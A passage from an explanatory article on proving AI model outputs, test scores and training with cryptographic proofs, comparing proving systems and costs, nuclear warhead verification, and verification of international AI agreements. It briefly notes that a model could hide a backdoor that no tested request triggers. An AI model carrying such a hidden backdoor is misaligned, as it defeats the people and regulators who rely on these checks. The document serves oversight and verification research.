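4. The developer multiplies each weight by 6 and adds the mask. This gives 7 + 18 = 25 and 1 + 30 = 31, which leave 3 and 9. It sends these masked weights to the checker.
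5. The checker runs the model on the masked weights and gets 2 × 3 + 4 × 9 = 42, which leaves 9. This should equal the masks' output plus six times the claimed output, 7 + 6 × 4 = 31, which also leaves 9.

The checker must also know that 3 and 9 came from the committed weights and masks. The developer therefore uses a type of commitment that people can add and multiply without opening, so the checker can work out what the commitment to the masked weights should be.

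A false output from the developer would have passed the check for at most one of the 11 numbers the checker might have picked. Real systems have so many possible numbers that a lucky guess is practically impossible. The checker can't recover the weights from 3 and 9 without knowing the masks. The output narrows the weights to the 11 pairs that would turn these inputs into 4, but the proof doesn't narrow them further.

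Running a real model takes billions of multiplications, along with rounding and other steps that simple algebra handles badly. Some systems list the permitted inputs and results of these steps in a table, and the proof shows that every step matches a row. Solberg counts about 700 billion of these lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights. Most systems also derive the checker's random numbers from a fingerprint of the developer's messages, so anyone can check the finished proof later without having taken part.

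### What a developer can prove

A developer can prove that a particular answer came from the committed weights. It can also prove a test score by proving that every answer came from those weights and that the marking was done correctly. The developer has to see the questions to run the model on them, so the proof keeps the weights secret but not the evaluator's questions. The evaluator could withhold the questions until the developer had committed to the weights, which would stop the developer from training the tested model on them. The developer could still train its next model on them, so the evaluator could not safely reuse them.

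Proofs can cover training as well. ZkAudit, a protocol that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues published in 2024, let a developer commit to its training data and weights and prove that training on the data had produced the weights. The developer could then answer auditors' questions with further proofs, such as whether the data included a copyrighted work. The researchers demonstrated this on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs of training to language models with up to 13 billion weights, but its reported times are sums of separate measurements on synthetic data, not the time for a complete training run.

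No developer can prove that its model is safe, because nobody has defined safety as a calculation. Somebody has to choose a narrower question that a computer can settle, such as whether the model refused at least 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests. The proof then guarantees the count, but the model could still have a backdoor that none of those requests triggers.

### Proving times and model sizes

Until recently, proofs were practical only for models far smaller than the leading ones. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports a proof for a toy language model on a laptop, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measures proofs for versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), Wang claims that the method supports DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, but gives times only for separate components. One matrix multiplication took more than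 two days, so a complete proof would have been far too slow to be practical on Wang's single workstation.

Two systems from 2026 are much faster. Solberg's Sable runs on one GPU. Anthropic's FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that has 400.7 billion weights but uses about 16 billion of them for each token. These details of FlashProve come from Solberg, whose system competes with it.

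| System | Model | Weights | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jolt Atlas* | Toy GPT | 250,000 | 14 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 526 seconds for 16 tokens |
| Wang | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 57 hours for one matrix multiplication |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 texts |

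*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and reports proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. These times are not directly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and proved different things. In the two cases with a baseline, proving took roughly 10 to 1,000 times as long as running the model.

Developers generally don't publish the sizes of the leading closed models, but GLM-5.1, the open model in Pour Demain's enclave trial, has about 744 billion weights. FlashProve's model is more than half that size, so size alone is no longer a decisive objection. The small amount of text each proof covers is now a bigger limitation. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token after a text of 1,024 tokens. Sable proves a whole reply and has handled 16,384 tokens, but an AI agent may work through far more.

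Sable is also not zero-knowledge, so each proof reveals a little about the computation. Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve does hide the weights.

Exact proofs need exact arithmetic, so the proofs in both systems apply to a whole-number version of the model, which differs slightly from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same first choice of next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. An overseer should repeat the safety tests on the version that the developer will serve, since small differences might matter more for a rare dangerous behaviour than for an average score.

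Song objects that commercial services don't run whole-number versions, so an honest provider will sometimes be unable to prove its real answers. Song's alternative leaves the service unchanged and proves that random samples of the work are correct to within a rounding tolerance. At its default settings, a provider could get just under half of the work wrong and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth requires over six times as many samples. The design comes from a preprint by one independent researcher, and the largest model in its main timing result has only 600 million weights.

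Full proofs would be more affordable as part of a spot check. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. At that price, proving 100 million requests a day would cost $6.4 million, but proving the 300 that a regulator picked would cost about $19. Even if a frontier model cost 100 times as much to prove, the total would be under $2,000 a day. The developer would have to keep enough information to reproduce any request and serve the version of the model that it can prove, but nobody from the regulator would need access to the weights.

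### Showing that a warhead is real

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for longer. A country that agrees to dismantle a warhead may need to show that it is not a dummy, but the measurements that would prove this could also reveal how to build one. The inspectors work for a rival country, so the overseers are also the people who must not learn the design.

An information barrier is a device that takes the secret measurements and shows only the conclusion, for example with a green or red light. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed such equipment together, and Britain and Norway later built their own prototype. The host fears that the device will record the secret measurements, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green. They can build two copies and let the inspector choose at random which to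 use and which to take apart, but both sides still have to trust complicated electronics.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way round this in 2014. Their test compares each warhead with one that the inspectors already accept as real, perhaps because they picked it from a missile on duty. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead into a set of detectors, and each neutron that registers leaves a bubble. The host secretly loads each detector with bubbles beforehand, so that a real warhead will bring every total to the same number. If the host expects 3,000 bubbles behind one part of the warhead, it loads that detector with 2,000 to reach 5,000. Every detector behind a real warhead then shows about 5,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. A dummy that let through 3,500 neutrons at that point would bring the total to 5,500.

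The host could try to load the detectors so that a dummy warhead would pass. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors goes behind the accepted warhead and which goes behind the one under test. Detectors loaded for a dummy would give the wrong totals if placed behind the accepted warhead.

The 2014 paper tested the idea in computer simulations. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston demonstrated it with real neutrons, using arrangements of metal cubes in place of warheads. No arms-control treaty has adopted the test or used an information barrier to confirm that warheads are genuine. Past treaties between the United States and Russia mostly limited missiles, bombers and the warheads deployed on them, which inspectors could count without examining a warhead's design. The methods may well work, but the two countries have never needed them enough to agree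 on the details.

For AI, comparing a model with an accepted one is the easy part, because inspectors can compare their fingerprints with almost no effort. But this check has the same weakness as the warhead test. If inspectors were wrong to accept the first model, every exact copy will pass too.

### Checking an agreement between countries

If countries agreed to limit the training or use of powerful AI models, each would want evidence that the others were complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six largely independent layers of verification, so a country that defeated one could still be caught by another. The layers include security features built into AI chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection.

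A monitoring device could commit to a record of what a group of chips did, and inspectors could then have random parts of that work repeated on machines that both countries trust. Like the earlier spot check, this one needs repeatable computation, so the 2025 report covers ways to control random variation in a model's output. The machines could be set to release only a yes or no, as an information barrier does.

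The inspectors would also have to account for all the computing power. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 30 days they could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the declared work accounts for 90% of that, the remaining 2.6 × 10²⁴ is about a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That amount might not matter by itself, but a country could hide a large training run by using the undeclared computing power of four data centres, or of one data centre over four months.

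In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible. They argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. Countries could therefore start verifying agreements before the technology is ready, but they would have to show rivals more than they would like. Governments may accept this if they fear an uncontrolled race more than espionage.

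None of these proofs can reveal a data centre that a country has not declared, just as a warhead test cannot find a hidden warhead. Inspectors would have to look for undeclared sites by other means, such as satellite images, electricity use, records of chip sales and reports from people who work there.
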